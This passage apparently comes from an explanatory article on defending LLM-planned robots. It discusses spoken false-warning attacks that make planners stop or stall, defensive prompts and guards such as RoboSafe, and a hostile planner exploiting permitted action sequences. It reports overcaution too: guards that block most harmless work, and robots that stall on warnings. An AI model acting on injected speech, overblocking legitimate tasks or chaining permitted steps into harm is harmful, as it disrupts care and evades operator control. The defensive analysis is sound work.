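| Two different | 77.5% | 96.7% | 65.8% | 90.0% |
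| Same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

Repeating a warning sometimes made it less effective, but using different warnings helped on every model. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. When a robot stopped after two different warnings, its written reasoning cited more than one kind of signal 63 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent after a repeated warning.

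Another possible explanation is that more phrases give the attacker more chances to include one that works. To test this, the team compared pairs of stop orders with pairs that combined a stop order and a hazard report. The mixed pairs did only slightly better (31.3 versus 28.0 percent), so the extra chances could still explain part of the effect.

Combining independent evidence is normally good safety engineering. A fire is much more likely if a smoke detector and a heat sensor both go off than if one of them goes off twice. But two sentences from the same hidden speaker aren't independent, and the planner can't tell from a transcript that they share a source.

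In the paper's tables, the highest rate, 98.3 percent, comes from the three different warnings above, not from conversations with several turns, as its summary states. In four-turn conversations, the rate peaked at 87.0 percent, on Qwen. Counting false alerts and waiting as well as stops, Qwen was disrupted in 99.5 percent of those turns.

Steinberg and Gal's conclusion that conversation makes the attack three to four times as effective seems too strong. Gemini and GPT-5-Nano stopped less often in conversation than they had after one of the five best phrases, so the choice of phrases may account for much of the difference.

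### How the operator's orders reach the planner

The researchers tried three ways of routing speech. The stop rates for these are much lower than those above because they are averages across all 15 phrases and all seven prompts.

| Routing | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and bystanders share one transcript | 8.1% | 6.7% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| Shared transcript, with speakers labeled as verified or unknown | 10.4% | 6.5% | 4.9% | 14.0% |
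| Operator sends text separately | 3.9% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 3.0% |

Sending the operator's commands separately cut the rate by half or more on every model but never to zero. The planner still received the bystanders' speech and could still act on it. Labels clearly helped only InternVL, which suggests that a provenance label does little unless something outside the model enforces it. (One passage describes the separate-text test as putting the hostile words in the operator's own message, which would be a different experiment, so the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain.)

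### Stops that came back as waiting

One of the seven prompts has the model trust speech, and the other six are meant to defend against false warnings. The table averages the four models' results for a single warning from the five best phrases.

| Instruction to the planner | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust speech | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Obey only the registered operator's voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
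| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Slow down and alert someone, but don't stop | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings in five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |
| Ignore all warnings in the transcript | 11.7% | 40.9% |

The voice rule did little because a transcript contains no voice to check. The last two prompts prevented most stops, but the robot often stalled instead. When told to ignore warnings, Qwen stopped in only 10 percent of trials, but in 88 percent it used its turn to acknowledge the warning. It often stalled under this prompt even without an attack, so the attack itself added 31.5 percentage points of disruption.

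A robot that keeps acknowledging warnings looks as if it is working, so its owner may not notice the attack. Staff who keep getting false alerts may begin to ignore real ones.

Steinberg and Gal report that every defense that reduced attacks also reduced responses to real hazards. The clearest figures are for the prompt that told models to ignore warnings. As expected, all four models responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazards under that prompt. GPT-5-Nano, which resisted the attack best under the same prompt, responded to 0.6 percent.

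The conflict arises because a real warning and a false one can contain the same words. If the robot requires three warnings, it ignores an honest person who shouts once, but an attacker with a speaker can play three. The study tested only prompts as defenses, so a defense elsewhere in the robot might work better. Steinberg and Gal recommend voice checks before transcription, hardware interlocks and separate classifiers, but didn't test them.

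### Who may stop the robot and who may restart it

Stopping and restarting can require different authority. The EU's Machinery Regulation gives stop controls priority over start controls. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. A remote supervisor may start an autonomous mobile machine only if they can see its working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working.

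Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot has a similar asymmetry. According to the company's *Robot Services*, any one active emergency stop prevents the motors from powering on, whereas a program must hold a lease to move the robot.

A hospital could arrange these rights in several ways:

| Arrangement | After a false spoken warning | After a visitor's genuine shout |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may stop the robot, and the planner may restart it | The robot pauses, as often as the warning plays | The robot stops, but a hostile planner can restart it immediately |
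| Anyone may stop the robot, but only an authenticated person may restart it | The robot waits for that person | The robot stops and stays stopped |
| Only independent hazard sensors may stop it | Nothing happens | Nothing happens unless a sensor detects the hazard |
| Only a hardwired emergency button may stop it | Nothing happens | Nothing happens until someone reaches the button |

Authenticated restart protects people from a hostile planner, but it also makes false alarms more disruptive, because a few words can put the robot out of service until a nurse arrives. Independent sensors can check some of the claims that fooled the models. For example, a temperature sensor on the motor would show whether the reported fault was real. But a visitor might notice that a patient is about to step out from behind a closed door, and no sensor on the robot can detect that.

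Requiring two sensors to agree before the robot stops makes false stops rarer but missed hazards more common. Suppose each sensor independently misses 1 percent of hazards and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of shifts. If either sensor can stop the robot, the pair misses 0.01 percent of hazards but causes a false stop on about 2 percent of shifts. If both must agree, the pair misses about 2 percent of hazards and causes a false stop on 0.01 percent of shifts. Requiring agreement also lets an attacker who can blind one sensor prevent every stop.

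The hospital should have a hardwired button whatever else it chooses, because the button works even when the planner is hostile and its computer has failed. Under the EU regulation, emergency stops are a backup to other protection and not a substitute for it.

It is reasonable to let any shout cause a short pause and save the lasting stop for the button and the safety sensors. A small speech detector outside the planner could trigger the pause, and no spoken "all clear" could shorten it. If the sensors found nothing, the gate would let the robot continue its existing mission. The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself if this creates no hazard. After someone pressed the button, only an authenticated person who had looked at the area could restart the robot.

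An attacker can still use false alarms to slow the robot down. A loudspeaker that triggers a 10-second pause every 30 seconds takes away a third of the robot's working time. After several unexplained pauses, the robot should call someone to look for the cause, but it should keep responding to warnings because the next one may be real.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stop can hurt someone if the robot is holding something up, including itself. Boston Dynamics warns that abruptly cutting Spot's motor power makes the robot drop. The company's *E-Stop Service* therefore offers two kinds of stop, one that cuts power immediately and one in which the robot tries to halt and sit down first. On a staircase, an immediate cut could make the robot fall onto someone below.

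Spot's software stop also works by regular check-ins. If a registered device misses its deadline, the robot turns off motor power. As with very short permissions for the excavator, the drawback is that anyone who can jam the network can stop the robot. (Since version 3.3 of the software, owners have been able to run the robot without this service.)

The excavator's load-retaining stop showed that stopping safely may require further movement. The controller should choose that movement from measured conditions such as load, slope and speed, because a hostile planner allowed to choose would pick the most harmful one. Chepuri and Srivastava also allow their preapproved emergency actions only under narrow conditions. Without those conditions, a false emergency could send the delivery robot home still carrying the medicine, much as the missing battery condition could.

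Delay can cause harm even when the robot is standing still. One task in the Haifa study was to take a walker to a resident. If the robot stops halfway, the resident may try to get up without the walker.

### Permitted steps that do harm together

A stop can also leave a job half done. Suppose the hospital robot has an arm and collects a vaccine from a refrigerator. Its mission allows it to open the refrigerator and drive to Station 101. If it opens the refrigerator and then drives to the station without closing the door, the remaining vaccines get warm. Both steps are authorized, and neither involves a collision or excessive speed.

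Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* that checks on single steps can miss harm from the sequence as a whole.

A gate that keeps a record of past actions could stop the robot from leaving the refrigerator open. After the robot opened the door, the gate would block it from driving away until a door sensor showed that the door was closed. The record has to survive a restart and a change of mission, or a hostile planner could open the door on one mission and drive away on the next. Robots also have to share the record if a second robot might drive off with the job unfinished. However, a broken door sensor would trap the robot beside the refrigerator. The rule would also keep the robot there when it was ordered to clear the way for an emergency trolley, unless the rule had an exception for such orders.

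*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard whose rules can require one action to come before another, follow it within a set number of steps, or follow it immediately. For example, a robot that turns on a stove may have to turn it off within two steps. A vision-language model works out the rules from the user's instruction, and ordinary code checks them before each action. If the robot is about to break a rule, the guard inserts the missing action and then resumes the plan.

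The system also judges single actions in context, such as turning on a microwave with a fork inside. In simulated household tasks, it did better than AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, and ThinkSafe, which uses a model to judge each action.

| Guard | Hazardous tasks carried out | Long tasks planned safely | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 10.0% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 9.3% | 91.2% |
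| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 36.7% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe blocked most of the hazards but also about three quarters of the harmless work. RoboSafe reduced harmless work by only about 7 percentage points, but robots using it still failed to plan nearly two thirds of the long tasks safely. Because the rules about history come from the instruction, a hostile user might also influence them. The refrigerator rule would be safer in a policy written by hospital staff.

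Checking history with a model can also add delay. The RoboSafe tests showed almost none, but Wang and colleagues measured 22.81 seconds of guard time per safe task, compared with practically none for AgentSpec. The two groups may have timed different steps.

Some harm builds up from actions that are fine each time. If every collection leaves the refrigerator open for 20 seconds, three in an hour may be acceptable and ten may not. A gate can enforce a budget, allowing the next action only if

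c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B,

where each c is the cost of one action, including the proposed one, and B is the limit. With B set at 60 seconds an hour, the gate refuses the fourth collection although it is identical to the first. A ward that needs five collections in an hour has to wait for two of them or send a person. A hostile planner can also use up the budget on pointless openings, so the limit that protects the vaccines gives it another way to stop deliveries.

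History rules and budgets cover only combinations that somebody foresaw. A model that predicts the consequences of actions is meant to catch the others. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes such a model for software agents. It estimates the risk of a proposed step from everything the agent has done so far, then passes the step, blocks it, or holds it when the evidence is weak or risk has been building up. On the hospital robot, a similar model might flag an open refrigerator without a specific rule for it. However, each mistaken hold would delay a delivery, and a hostile planner could look for sequences whose harm the model fails to predict. It therefore makes more sense to use the model to refuse additional steps than to replace the fixed rules with it.

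### When the operator signs the wrong mission

Even a perfect gate can only enforce the mission the operator signed. An operator tired of approving changes might sign a mission that allows delivery to every station on the floor. The false notice about Station 101 would then work again, because the mission allows delivery to Station 103.

Software could flag such a mission before anyone signs it. A delivery of one package rarely needs 12 possible destinations, and the hospital could require a second person to approve any mission with more than one destination. This would delay some legitimate errands, such as a round that drops supplies at several stations.

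A malicious operator is harder to stop. Someone at the pharmacy could sign a narrow, well-formed mission to carry controlled drugs to a loading dock, then meet the robot there and steal them. The proofs for AuthGuard-R exclude malicious operators, and Chepuri and Srivastava say that cryptography can't decide whether an operator's decision is ethical. Working physical limits would still keep the robot from running someone over on the operator's orders, but they wouldn't prevent the theft.

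The main protection is to limit what any one person can sign. Chepuri and Srivastava allow the number of approvals required for an action to be set either in the mission or in a separate policy for the organization. The separate policy is much safer here, because an operator who sets the number in the mission could require only one approval. The hospital could require a pharmacist and a ward nurse to approve every movement of controlled drugs, with neither able to change that policy or use the other's key.

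Two people can still conspire, and a thief with both keys can sign as both people. A log of signed missions would at least record which keys authorized the trip to the loading dock, as long as the key holders can't delete it.
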